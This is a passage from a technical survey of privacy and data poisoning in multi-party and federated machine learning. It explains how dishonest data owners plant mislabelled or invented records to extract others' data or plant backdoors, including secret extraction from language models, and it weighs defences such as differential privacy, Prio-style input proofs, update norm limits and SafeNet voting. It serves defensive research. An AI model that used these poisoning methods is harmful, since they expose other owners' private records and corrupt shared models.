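False records can harm the other data owners even if nobody relies on the model's predictions. Each owner usually gets to query the finished model, and the answers depend on everyone's records. A dishonest owner can contribute records chosen to make those answers reveal more about the others.

### Leakage without poisoning

A curious owner can learn about another owner's data even from a model trained on honest data. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) studies two parties who train a joint model on their pooled records. One party then queries the model to learn about the make-up of the other's data. A bank might do this to estimate how many of a competitor's customers have high incomes. The researchers assumed a perfect MPC protocol and trained their models in the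 clear.

The curious party first trains about 100 "shadow models" of its own on similar data, half on data with few high earners and half on data with many. It sends the same queries, at most 1,000, to every shadow model and learns how the answers differ between the two cases. Then it sends those queries to the joint model, which returns a probability for each class, not just the predicted label.

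In the main tests, either a third or two thirds of the other party's records had the attribute in question, so a random guess would be right half the time. With census records and a model that predicted education, the attack was right in 98 percent of cases for income and 83 percent for gender. For the gender of patients in a medical dataset, it was right in only 61 percent. Removing the attribute before training lowered the census figures only to 96 and 81 percent, because other columns, such as occupation, are correlated with income and gender.

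The attack gets harder with more than two parties, since the attacker cannot easily tell whose data have the property. A party that joins an existing group is more exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the curious party would not alter its own data, because it might be exposed by a worse model and lose the other party's trust. Later studies dropped this assumption.

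### Poisoning to learn about a group

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) was the first study of poisoning as a way to increase leakage. The attacker sees only predicted labels, which are all that some prediction services return.

As a simplified example, suppose four hospitals contribute a total of 900 patient records, and a fifth wants to know whether 30 or 70 percent of those patients smoke. In either case, treatment failed for 40 percent of the smokers. The fifth hospital adds 100 invented records of smokers for whom treatment failed.

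| | If 30% smoke | If 70% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the honest records | 270 | 630 |
| Failed treatments among them | 108 | 252 |
| Failed treatments after poisoning | 208 of 370 (56%) | 352 of 730 (48%) |
| Prediction for a typical smoker | Failure | Success |

Without the false records, the model would predict success in both cases. With them, a single predicted label gives away the answer. In general, if a share p of the training data is poisoned, a fraction t of the honest records has the property, and a fraction q of those has the attacker's chosen label, the fraction with that label becomes

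q′ = (p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p)).

The smaller t is, the more the false records count.

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on census records and Enron emails, mostly with logistic regression and training sets of 1,000 or 2,000 records. For every property tested, an attacker who controlled 9 to 10 percent of the data could tell two possible frequencies apart more than 90 percent of the time. One property was whether an email had a negative tone, which was not a column in the data. Another was a random bit added to each record. Without poisoning, attacks on the random bit did no better than guessing, because the bit does not help a model make predictions.

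In this attack, the model leaks because it has learned general patterns well, whereas many privacy problems arise because a model memorises its training data. Measures against memorisation would therefore not stop the attack. Chase and colleagues proved that it works against any training method that generalises well enough, provided there are enough cases whose outcome is uncertain.

A year later, *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) made the attack much more efficient. The attacker normally sees the model's confidence in its answers. Poisoning shifts this confidence by an amount that depends on how common the property is. To distinguish two possible frequencies, the attacker needs only four shadow models for each to learn how confidence shifts. The earlier attack used 500 shadow models. In a comparison on census data, SNAP took 13.6 seconds instead of 768. With 3 percent of the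 data poisoned, it correctly determined whether 30 or 50 percent of the people were women 91 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the earlier attack.

Attacks on rare groups require even less poison. With 0.4 percent of the data poisoned, SNAP could distinguish whether women in sales made up 1 or 3.5 percent of the records with 96 percent accuracy. Eight false records were enough to detect with 95 percent accuracy whether the data contained anyone from a very small group, such as people from Germany. A version that used only the model's predicted labels was 94 to 100 percent accurate with 1.1 to 5.7 percent of the data poisoned.

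SNAP can also estimate a frequency without starting from two guesses. Construction workers made up 3.0 percent of one dataset. The estimate of their share was 32.6 percent without poisoning and 3.1 percent when 1 percent of the data was poisoned.

The damage to the model is small enough to escape notice. Chaudhari and colleagues found that its F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to uneven classes, fell by at most 8 percent and hardly changed at low poisoning rates. Someone who could look at the training data might still detect the attack, as Chase and colleagues note, but in MPC nobody can look at those data.

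### Poisoning to expose one person

An attacker can also target a single record. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who adds false data once and can then only query the model. In membership inference, the attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether another owner's training data include it. To find out, the attacker contributes copies of the photograph with a wrong label.

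In one example, the target was a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, the model's confidence that it was a ship was 99.99 to 100 percent if the picture was in the training data and 99.98 to 100 percent if it was not, so the two ranges overlapped almost completely. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, the model's confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 percent if the correctly labelled original was also there, and at most 2.4 percent if it was not. The mislabelled copies had made the original an outlier, and outliers have an unusually large effect on a model.

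Correctly labelled copies would not have worked, because the model would have classified the ship correctly with high confidence whether or not the original was in the training data.

The table shows the share of targets the attack identified when it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 others. The photographs come from CIFAR-10. The last row covers people in a census dataset whose other details the attacker knows.

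| Goal | Poisoned records | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether one photograph was used | 8 per target (0.03% of the data) | 7% | 59% |
| Find out which of another owner's photographs were used | Half the training data | 9% | 16% |
| Infer that a person is a woman | 16 per target | 1% | 30% |

The attack did the most harm to records that were previously safe. For the 5 percent of photographs that were hardest to identify, four false copies raised the attack's success rate from 0.1 to 43 percent. Poisoning made little difference to outliers, which were already easy to identify. A patient with a very typical record therefore cannot rely on its being typical to keep it private.

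In the second row, two hospitals contribute equal amounts of data, and one is dishonest. The dishonest hospital's attack is weaker, but it affects all of the other hospital's records at once. If the attacker aims to find only half of those records, poisoning reduces the share of false alarms from 24 to 3 percent.

In the census experiment, the attack without poisoning did worse than guessing a person's gender from their other details. The model trained without poisoning apparently revealed nothing more about that person, but the poisoned one did. The experiment used a small three-layer network, a more realistic size for MPC training than the large image models in the other two rows.

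Tramèr and colleagues also hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An attacker who inserted 64 passages, about 0.3 percent of the data, and chose the text before the secret needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, down from 9,018. That the attacker can choose this text is a strong assumption, though it would hold if the attacker designed the form that people fill in. Poisoning helped less when the attacker could not choose the text.

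### Results from 2026

*TabPATE* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model reads labelled records as part of its input instead of training on them. It measures the chance that an attack scores a record that is present higher than one that is absent, so 0.5 means guessing. With 20 mislabelled copies, the average over several datasets rose from 0.73 to 0.96. The attack became almost perfect on credit records but reached only 0.83 on blood donor data.

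*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracts secrets such as the social security number in a form. The attacker knows what the form looks like but has never seen the secret number. They contribute similar forms with other numbers, prepared so that training makes the model treat those numbers as unlikely. The true number then becomes an isolated exception that the model has to memorise. With poisoned data alone, the attack extracted up to 86 percent of the secrets from language models and up to 83 percent from models that also process images. To prepare the false records, the attacker needs a model of the same design as the target, and members of a consortium would normally know that design.

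### The security proof

None of these attacks contradicts the proofs behind MPC, because a trusted party given the same data would have returned the same revealing model. The hospital that entered a zero did this on a small scale, choosing an input that made the correct output reveal another hospital's exact count.

Tramèr and colleagues contrast this with a classic MPC problem in which two millionaires find out who is richer. The output reveals one bit, whatever they enter. No comparable limit is known for a neural network, and an owner can increase the leakage by choosing which data to enter. They conclude that the security model of MPC does not cover some privacy violations. This is a fair criticism of relying on the proof alone, because hospitals care about what their partners learn, whether from the messages or the model.

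Keeping the model in shares does not solve the problem as long as owners can obtain predictions. Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, which servers could do without seeing their contents. But the limit would have to be low, since 100 queries were enough for 92 percent accuracy in one of their tests with 5 percent poisoning.

### What differential privacy limits

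Differential privacy addresses the output directly. Its bound holds for any training data, including poisoned data, so false copies cannot give a record more influence than the bound allows. Applied to membership inference, the definition gives

share of members identified ≤ e^ε · share of non-members wrongly flagged + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, an attack that may wrongly flag only one in 1,000 non-members can correctly identify at most about 0.74 percent of members. Tramèr and colleagues identified 59 percent without this protection. At ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it rules out practically nothing.

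Differential privacy is meant to hide individuals while letting people learn aggregate facts. In the smoking example, the two possible datasets differ in 360 records. In the simplest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes 360ε for 360 records, which is far too weak to hide the difference. SNAP still worked when Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues ran it against models trained with differential privacy. The table compares its accuracy with the theoretical limit on membership inference at one false alarm in 1,000, ignoring the tiny δ. The attacker poisoned 4 percent of the data in the third column and 6 percent in the fourth.

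| ε | Limit on membership inference | SNAP: are 10% or 25% Black? | SNAP: are 15% or 30% white men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Practically none | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 98% | 75% |

SNAP's accuracy fell to 75 percent only when the model had become nearly useless for white men, with an F1 score of 0.07 out of 1.

A guarantee for each owner would also hide aggregates, because it limits how much a hospital's entire dataset can affect the model. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko mention this option but warn that it may reduce accuracy, which can suffer even when the guarantee covers only single records. With five hospitals, the model would have to come out almost the same if any one of them left, so it could learn little from data that only one hospital has. The loss of accuracy is easier to accept when there are thousands of owners who each contribute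 a little data.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler measure that limits how strongly any one record can affect training but adds no noise. A moderate limit worked well against mislabelled copies of a single target. It did not help when the attacker owned half the data, and ordinary membership inference remained effective. A much stricter limit made ordinary membership inference almost no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 91 to 87 percent, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success rate.

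Al Mamun and colleagues report that differential privacy stopped their poisoned models from writing out the secret, but the attacker could still recover it by submitting candidate numbers and measuring how well the model predicted each one and its close neighbours. They describe this as bypassing differential privacy at settings that keep the model usable.

That description needs qualifying, because the differential privacy guarantee covers everything anyone can compute from the model. If a secret is one of a million equally likely numbers and appears in a single record, then at ε = 2 no method can guess it on the first try with a probability above about 7 in a million, plus δ. An attack that does much better must benefit from a larger ε, a secret that appears in several records, a short list of candidates or a faulty implementation. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a weak guarantee,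 because Al Mamun and colleagues found that adding enough noise to stop the attack seriously damaged the model.

### Adding the noise inside MPC

MPC can make differential privacy more accurate. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reviews 22 works that combine differential privacy with cryptography. If every owner adds noise before sharing its data, nobody has to trust anyone else, but the noise accumulates, so the error in a joint count grows with the square root of the number of owners. With MPC, servers can instead add noise once to the hidden total without a trusted party, and the error does not grow with the number of owners. With 10,000 owners, this makes the error roughly 100 times smaller.

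A server that generates this noise could subtract it from the released model, so some designs assign the task to a server that never sees the output. In others, each party adds a small part of the noise, or the servers generate it jointly under MPC. Capano and colleagues consider adding noise at every training step the most practical choice for neural networks, but none of the 22 works has the servers generate that noise jointly, probably because it would be too slow.

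Training on outsourced data can already take 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Differential privacy also requires the system to compute a separate correction for each record and cap the correction's size. A simple implementation of this made training a three-layer network take up to 200 times as long. Federated learning is about ten times faster than outsourced training, but it reveals intermediate versions of the model.

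*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in federated learning, the noise weakens simple backdoors but can hide poisoned updates from the filters meant to catch them. The countermeasures the paper tested reduced accuracy or privacy.

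## Checking the form and origin of hidden inputs

Differential privacy limits a computation's output, but servers can also check the inputs, even though they hold only shares of them. They can check an input's form by themselves, but need an outside issuer to confirm its origin.

### Verifiable secret sharing

Verifiable secret sharing lets servers confirm that an owner's shares are consistent before they start computing. A classic version, which Paul Feldman published in 1987, works with Shamir's scheme. In the earlier example, an owner used the line 5 + 3z modulo 17 to share the number 5, so the three servers received 8, 11 and 14. In Feldman's version, the owner also publishes the line's two coefficients in disguise, as exponents of a public number. If that number is 8 and the arithmetic is modulo 103, the owner publishes

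8^5 = 14 and 8^3 = 100.

The powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares. Server 1 should hold 5 + 3, so it multiplies the two published numbers and gets 14 · 100, which is 61 modulo 103. This equals 8^8, so its share, 8, is correct. Server 3 should hold 5 + 3·3, so it computes 14 · 100³, which is 34, and this equals 8^14. If the owner had sent it 15 instead of 14, it would have compared 34 with 8^15, which is 66, and complained. The owner must then publish a share that passes the test or drop out.

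Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from the published value. But anyone can test a guess, and if the secret is a yes-or-no answer, two guesses are enough. A Pedersen commitment avoids this by adding a random number r:

C = g^x · h^r,

where g and h are public. For every possible x there is an r that gives the same C, so the commitment reveals nothing about x. At the same time, the owner has no practical way to open it later as a different number.

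With replicated sharing, the two holders of each piece can compare their copies. Additive shares are always consistent, so the servers only need to check whether the hidden value is acceptable.

### Proving that a hidden number is a bit

In *Prio*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) developed a practical way to check the form of hidden inputs when collecting statistics from large numbers of phones, cars or browsers. Each client sends additive shares of its number to a few servers, which add up what they receive and publish only their totals.

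Without further checks, one client can ruin the result. Suppose each phone should report 1 if a certain app is installed and 0 otherwise. A developer who wants the app to look popular could share a huge number instead, and the servers would add it to the sum without detecting the error.

In Prio, the client therefore sends a proof along with its data. The system's operator writes down what a valid input looks like, using only additions and multiplications. For a yes-or-no answer x, with arithmetic modulo a prime, the condition is

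x(x − 1) = 0.

If x(x − 1) is zero modulo a prime, one of its factors must be zero, so x has to be 0 or 1. The servers could compute this product on shares and reveal the result, but an input with thousands of entries would require thousands of joint multiplications. The client knows x, so it can do the multiplications itself and let the servers check them all at once.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 17 and the client's answer is x = 1. The check has one multiplication, with the inputs 1 and 0.

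1. The client chooses two random lines that take these values at t = 1, such as f(t) = 3 − 2t and g(t) = 5 − 5t. It multiplies them to get a curve h(t), so h(1) is the result of the multiplication.
2. It sends the servers shares of f(0), g(0) and the coefficients of h. Since the servers already have shares of x, they can work out shares of both lines without communicating.
3. The servers pick a random number r and test whether f(r) · g(r) equals h(r).
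4. They reveal h(1), which must be 0.

Now suppose the client cheats with x = 4. Its lines have the values 4 and 3 at t = 1, so the true product is 12. For the servers to get a 0 instead, the client has to send a false curve h. The difference f(t)g(t) − h(t) is then a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is not zero everywhere, so it is zero for at most two values of t. The client has to commit to h before the servers choose r.

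The servers still have to multiply f(r) by g(r), and the client also supplies the random triple for this. A false triple would shift the result by a constant, which might hide the false curve. To prevent this, the servers test

r · (f(r)g(r) − h(r)) = 0.

The polynomial t(f(t)g(t) − h(t)) has no constant term, so adding a constant can never cancel it. The servers therefore do not need to check the triple separately, as Miao and colleagues' servers do. For a condition with M multiplications and arithmetic modulo p, a cheating client escapes with probability at most

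(2M + 1)/p.

This is 3/17 in the example, but negligible when p is around 2^128.

The argument depends on p being prime. Many training systems work modulo 2^64, where the polynomial 2^63·t is zero for every even t. A single random test would give little assurance there, so those systems need a different proof.

### Ranges, labels and records

To prove that a number lies in a range, a client can break it into bits. In the 2017 version of Prio, it shares x together with bits β₀, β₁ and so on. It then proves that each β is 0 or 1 and that

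x = β₀ + 2β₁ + 4β₂ + …

Five bits allow any number from 0 to 31. The current specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* by Barnes, Cook and colleagues, allows any maximum by changing the last bit's weight. If no hospital can treat more than 30 patients with the rare tumour, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15, which add up to 30. East can encode its true count of 20 as 1 + 4 + 15, but no combination of these weights gives 50. The servers calculate the count from the shared bits, so East cannot submit a count that differs from them.

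Similar conditions cover much of what training systems expect from data owners, such as one-hot labels. The bit test alone would be enough to check the coordinate bits that Damie and colleagues assume are valid. However, a client can only prove things about data it knows, so a hospital cannot prove on its own that none of the patients in its upload also appear in another hospital's.

Prio can also train a simple model. For linear regression on one feature, each client shares x, x², y and xy and proves that the four numbers are consistent with each other and that x and y are in range. The servers add up the contributions and calculate the coefficients from the sums. In the 2017 tests, five servers on two continents processed 2,608 records per second with the proofs and 2,687 without them when each record had two features. With twelve features, the proofs roughly halved the speed, from 2,547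 to 1,312 records per second. The servers also learn some averages and correlations in the data. The method does not extend to neural networks, because these cannot be trained from a few fixed sums.

It is also less suitable for computing the median, which would limit the influence of a single lying hospital. If there are few possible values, the servers can count how often each occurs and find the median from the counts. For large ranges, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh proved that no short encoding allows the exact median to be computed.

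Prio protects clients' privacy as long as one server is honest, but a correct result requires all of them to be honest. A cheating server can falsify the total or get a valid submission rejected. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh chose to accept this because tolerating cheating servers would weaken privacy. If s servers can produce the right result despite k cheaters, they can protect privacy against at most s − k − 1 dishonest servers. A two-server system that tolerated one cheater would therefore not protect privacy against even one dishonest server. They also argue that an operator can replace a few known servers but cannot police millions of clients.

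### The standard and its deployments

Two linked specifications are turning Prio into an internet standard, but neither was final in late October 2026. Barnes and colleagues specify the cryptography, including an improved version called Prio3. Their document comes from the research counterpart of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, and its intended status is informational. According to its public record, the research body's steering group began voting on it on 18 October, and three members had recorded "no objection" by 29 October. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies the messages between clients and exactly two servers. It is on the IETF's standards track and has its working group's support.

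The specifications also address problems that the basic idea leaves open. With some types of check, for example, a dishonest client may be able to test false proofs on its own computer and send only one that works. For these checks, Barnes and colleagues recommend keeping the chance that a false proof passes close to 2^−128.

In 2020, ISRG, a non-profit organisation, built a service based on Prio to measure how well Covid-19 exposure apps worked, and it processed more than 12 billion values. Jones and Geoghegan report in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (2026) that the service's successor, Divvi Up, has handled over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. One of its users is the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains that Firefox's developers want to detect sudden slowdowns on websites without collecting sensitive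 information about individuals.

This is good evidence that servers can check hidden inputs on a large scale. But the service computes only simple statistics such as sums and histograms, and Jones and Geoghegan credit much of its speed to this restriction. In their view, the hardest obstacle was the organisational one of finding an independent party willing to run the second server. Hospitals that want to train a model on shared data face the same problem.

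### Checking model updates

In federated learning, each hospital's input is an update, a list of changes to the model's coefficients. Updates can reveal a lot about the records, so many systems use secure aggregation, which discloses only the sum of the updates.

One common method uses masks that cancel out. Suppose North, South and East want to add their counts of 12, 7 and 20. North and South agree on the mask 30, North and East on 5, and South and East on 11. North sends 12 + 30 + 5 = 47, South sends 7 − 30 + 11 = −12, and East sends 20 − 5 − 11 = 4. The three messages add up to 39, the same total as the original counts. Real systems draw the masks at random from a large range, so the individual messages reveal nothing.

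The server cannot check whether a masked update is reasonable, so a dishonest participant can magnify its update until it dominates the sum. The usual defence is to limit the update's size, or norm. The L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The update (3, −4, 0) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5.

*RoFL* (2021) describes a single-server system in which participants commit to every entry of their update and prove that the entries are within range. An L2 limit also requires commitments to the squares of the entries, which adds considerably to the computation and communication. The L2 limit is still popular because it allows a few large changes if the others are small. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the length of the type of proof RoFL uses grows only with the logarithm of the number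 of entries, but the time needed to create and check it grows in proportion to that number.

EIFFeL combines verifiable secret sharing with the kind of proof used in Prio. Participants hold shares of one another's updates and help check them. Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaFL* that this requires an honest public bulletin board and several rounds of work from participants.

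ACORN adds proofs to aggregation with masks. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) says ACORN can check conditions including limits on range, norm and sparsity (how many entries are non-zero). *Armadillo* (2025) explains that the participants and the server also have to verify that the masks the server removes match the participants' commitments. Otherwise, a participant could prove that its update is small but use its mask to introduce a large change. In the ACORN-detect version, the server can detect cheating, but a cheater can still prevent the server from getting a result.

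ELSA and AlphaFL split each update into shares held by two servers, which check the update's norm using those shares. In ELSA, the participants speed this up by supplying random triples and similar material, much as in Mohassel and Zhang's faster variant. Jiang and colleagues criticise ELSA because it does not guarantee a correct result if a server cheats.

AlphaFL adds authentication tags, as Muse does, so that a server cannot alter an update unnoticed. The servers combine all the entries with random weights and check one tag for the combination. In the faster version, each participant knows the secret key behind the tags and computes the tags itself. This is safe only if no participant colludes with a server, because the server could then use the key to forge tags. A second version is safe even with such collusion.

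| System | Condition on each update | Who has to be honest | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | L∞ or L2 norm | The server, to apply the checks | Proofs for every entry |
| EIFFeL | Any agreed condition | The bulletin board and enough participants | Several rounds of work for participants |
| ACORN | Range, sparsity or norm | The server, to apply the checks | Proofs about updates and masks |
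| ELSA | Norm | One of two servers for privacy, both for a correct result | A second, independent server |
| AlphaFL | L∞ and L2 norms | One of two servers | A second server and 25–79% more runtime than ELSA |

The runtime figure is for the version of AlphaFL without collusion, which also sends less data than ELSA. The overhead is modest for a system that detects a cheating server, although the servers can then only abort. The table does not give a common measure of speed for the other systems.

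AlphaFL's servers limit the size of each entry as well as the L2 norm because numbers can wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 256, for example, the square of 16 is 256, which becomes 0, so an L2 check alone could miss a large entry.

Someone also has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the servers reject updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients, and if it is too high, it stops few harmful updates. In RoFL, the server can estimate a limit from public data or base it on the median norm. AlphaFL calculates its L2 limit from the hidden updates and keeps it secret, so that an attacker cannot aim just below it. The servers also do not learn which updates failed, so they would not know which hospital to contact.

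Prio has a similar option for secret conditions, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest for spam detection. The client cannot prove that its input meets a condition it does not know, so the servers have to check the input themselves. This takes more work and protects privacy only against passive servers.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a check of the update's direction, in which the participant proves that the angle between its update and a public reference is small enough. This can catch an update that is small but points the wrong way, though it could also flag an update from an honest hospital whose patients differ from those of the other participants.

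### Signed data and commitments

A range proof doesn't show where a number came from. The servers need a statement from someone else to establish that, such as the laboratory that signs each test result in the earlier example. With certified inputs, the hospital shares the result and proves that the hidden value has a valid signature. The servers learn that the laboratory signed the value without learning the value itself.

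This is hard to do efficiently. Ordinary signature schemes first apply a hash function, which turns the data into a short fingerprint. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh optimistically estimate that one hash computation takes 300 multiplications, whereas checking that a value is 0 or 1 takes only one. Blanton and Jeong therefore adapted two signature schemes in 2018 so that parties could verify signatures on secret-shared inputs more easily. *Compute, but Verify*, by Dutta and colleagues, gives a general way to add input authentication to honest-majority protocols based on secret sharing.

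The trusted party in the security proof now accepts only signed data. A corrupt hospital can still replace its input, but only with other data that the laboratory has signed. This restricts the hospital much more than requiring its input to fall within a range.

The value of a signature depends on who signs and what the signature covers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests that participants sign the commitments to their own updates. That identifies the sender but does not show that anyone else has checked the data. A laboratory's signature is more informative, but it may cover only part of a record. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, for example, the photograph was genuine and only the label was false. The hospital's own doctors may judge whether a tumour shrank, in which case no outside issuer can vouch for the most important field.

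Even if its records are fully signed, the hospital could omit inconvenient patients or, unless the servers check for duplicates, submit the same patient's record many times. Training systems also usually rescale and round data before using it, so the hospital would have to prove that it calculated the new values correctly from the signed ones.

A commitment does not require an issuer. The hospital can publish a commitment to its table before a project begins and later prove that it is using the same table in every training run. This prevents it from changing its records after seeing a first model. The commitment does not show whether the records are true, but an auditor could later ask the hospital to open it and compare the table with the patients' files.

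### Poisoned inputs that pass every check

A limit on size is most useful against attacks that rely on a few extreme values. If 100 participants average their updates and each update's norm is at most 1, one attacker contributes at most 0.01 to the average in each round. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the model in one round. In logistic regression on shared records, a label of 40 can push the coefficients about 40 times as hard as a valid label, and the bit test rules out such labels. Range checks also prevent oversized inputs from causing overflows, though not overflows that arise later in training.

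These checks do not stop an attacker who submits many ordinary-looking values. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a height survey that accepts only values between 80 and 250 centimetres. If 1,000 honest people have an average height of 170 centimetres, one false report of 250 changes the average by less than a millimetre. A hundred such reports raise the average to about 177 centimetres. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend verifying clients' identities and limiting how much each client may send, but some applications have no user accounts. Hospitals are easier to identify, but each one normally contributes thousands of records.

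The backdoor attacks by Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 100 images from one owner. The images had pixels in range and valid digits as labels, so every proof described here would accept them unless an outside issuer had signed the labels. The same is true of the mislabelled copies that expose a single person and the invented records that reveal how many patients smoke.

Limits on updates do somewhat better, because a backdoor often requires a large change to the model. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which such limits worked well against many sophisticated attacks. The limits were less effective when the attacker chose rare inputs, because honest participants have few examples of these and their updates do little to correct the false rule. In tests in *RoFL*, this kind of backdoor lasted a long time despite the limit. An attacker can also stay below the limit by making smaller changes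 over many rounds.

*NOMAI* (2026), a federated learning system, explicitly defines an update as correct if it passes the check for the chosen condition. Its server counts the updates that fail and aborts if there are more than expected. A poisoned update that stays within the limit is correct by this definition, so it is not counted as a failure. Geoghegan and colleagues write that the servers can verify only that a measurement is "valid, not that it is true".

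## Limiting, filtering and tracing poisoned contributions

Servers cannot tell true records from false ones, but they can limit how much any one owner influences the predictions. They can also reject contributions that differ too much from the rest, or look for the owner responsible after the model makes a suspicious mistake. All these defences rely on most owners being honest.

### One vote per owner

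When the servers train one model on pooled records, a single data owner can plant a backdoor in it. Chaudhari and colleagues proposed SafeNet, a defence in which the owners train separate models that then vote.

1. Each owner sets aside some of its records for validation (a tenth in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest. It does this on its own computers, without cryptography.
2. It secret-shares the model and the validation records among the servers.
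3. The servers combine the validation records of all owners and compute, on shares, how accurate each model is on them. A model that scores above an agreed threshold φ gets a hidden 1, and any other model gets a hidden 0.
4. To classify a new case, the servers run every model on it, multiply each vote by the model's hidden bit, add up the votes and return the class with the most.

This lets a dishonest owner submit any model it likes, including one that no honest training would produce. But that model gets only one vote, so the number of false records the owner holds no longer matters.

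The filter in step 3 removes useless models, whether sabotage or unrepresentative data made them useless. It does not catch a typical backdoor, because a backdoored model is accurate on ordinary validation records. The vote protects against backdoors.

Separate training also helps with privacy. An honest hospital's model is trained only on that hospital's records, so the mislabelled copies in Tramèr and colleagues' attack cannot affect it.

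For stronger protection, the servers can add noise to the vote counts. Replacing one owner's model changes two of the counts by one vote each, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε gives ε-differential privacy per query for the owner's whole dataset. At ε = 1, the noise changes a count by two votes on average. This would usually not change the winner of an 18-to-2 vote, but it often would in a vote among five hospitals. The guarantee also weakens with every further query.

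### How many poisoned owners the vote tolerates

Let t of the m owners be poisoned, and let p be the highest error rate of any honest model. In the worst case, all t poisoned models vote for the wrong answer and (m − t)p honest models join them on average. The wrong votes stay below half on average if

t + (m − t)p < m/2,

which is the same as

t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

With 20 owners and an error rate of 20 percent, the limit is 20 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 7.5, so SafeNet tolerates at most seven poisoned owners.

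"Tolerates" is a generous word for what happens near this limit. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the vote is correct with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−δ²μ / (2 + δ)), where μ = (m − t)p and δ = (m − 2t)/(2μ) − 1,

apart from a small allowance for honest models that the filter removes by mistake. The table leaves out this allowance. Its last column comes from calculating the chances of the possible votes directly, under the same worst-case assumptions and counting ties as errors.

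| Poisoned owners out of 20 | Guaranteed by the theorem | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 96% |
| 5 | 39% | 84% |
| 7 | 3% | 50% |

The theorem is conservative, but the direct calculation still gives only an even chance of a correct answer with seven poisoned owners. A consortium that wants reliable predictions should plan for three or four poisoned owners.

The theorem also assumes that honest models make their errors independently, which is doubtful because models trained on similar patients are likely to make errors on the same patients. The assumption about the filter is easier to meet. In one example, ten owners allow for two poisoned contributions and set the threshold at 30 percent accuracy. The honest models can then be wrong up to 37.5 percent of the time, and about ten validation records from each owner are enough.

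For a single prediction, the servers can give a guarantee that does not depend on error rates or independence. If the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer stays the same as long as the number of poisoned owners is at most

⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a vote of 14 to 6, this is 4 − 1 = 3. If three owners switched sides, the vote would be 11 to 9, but with a fourth it would be tied. The certificate shows only that three poisoned owners could not have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because honest models make mistakes too.

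### SafeNet's results and costs

With one poisoned owner, the backdoors that always worked on pooled data succeeded in 0 to 4 percent of cases. Targeted attacks almost never worked on cases a model had classified confidently. On cases classified with low confidence, they still succeeded 10 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the data and the model, partly because models trained on unpoisoned data also misclassified some of them.

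Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a worst-case attacker who could choose a different set of poisoned owners for every test case. On handwritten ones and sevens, SafeNet withstood up to nine poisoned owners out of 20. On images of clothing, it withstood four out of ten, except in the uncertain cases.

The protection is weaker when the individual models are weak. With ten owners, SafeNet classified 62.8 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. This fell to 51.9 percent when it had to tolerate one poisoned owner and to 39.8 percent with two.

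Voting was nearly as accurate as pooled training. SafeNet reached about 89 percent on the ten digits and 84 percent on clothing, within half a percentage point of the pooled models. On the photographs, a pooled model reached 65 percent. Owners also got much better accuracy by taking part. In a dataset of handwriting from 100 people, the vote was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a model trained on one person's data.

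SafeNet trains much faster than pooled training because most of its training happens outside MPC. With four servers, active security and ten passes through the clothing data, pooled training of a network with three hidden layers would take nearly four hours and 2,803 gigabytes of communication. SafeNet took six minutes and 76 gigabytes, making it 39 times faster with 36 times less communication. These figures exclude each owner's local training. If an owner cannot train its own model, the servers can do it under MPC. With two such owners out of ten, SafeNet was still 1.82 times as fast as pooled training.

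Predictions are slower, however, because the servers have to run every model. For the clothing network, one prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. After about 600,000 predictions, the extra time would cancel out the time saved in training.

The owners can avoid most of this slowdown by starting from the same public model and retraining only its last layer. The servers then run the shared layers once and each owner's last layer separately. With this approach, predictions on clothing images took 1.62 times as long as with a single model, and the difference was negligible for a large image network. However, the owners have to trust that nobody has tampered with the public model.

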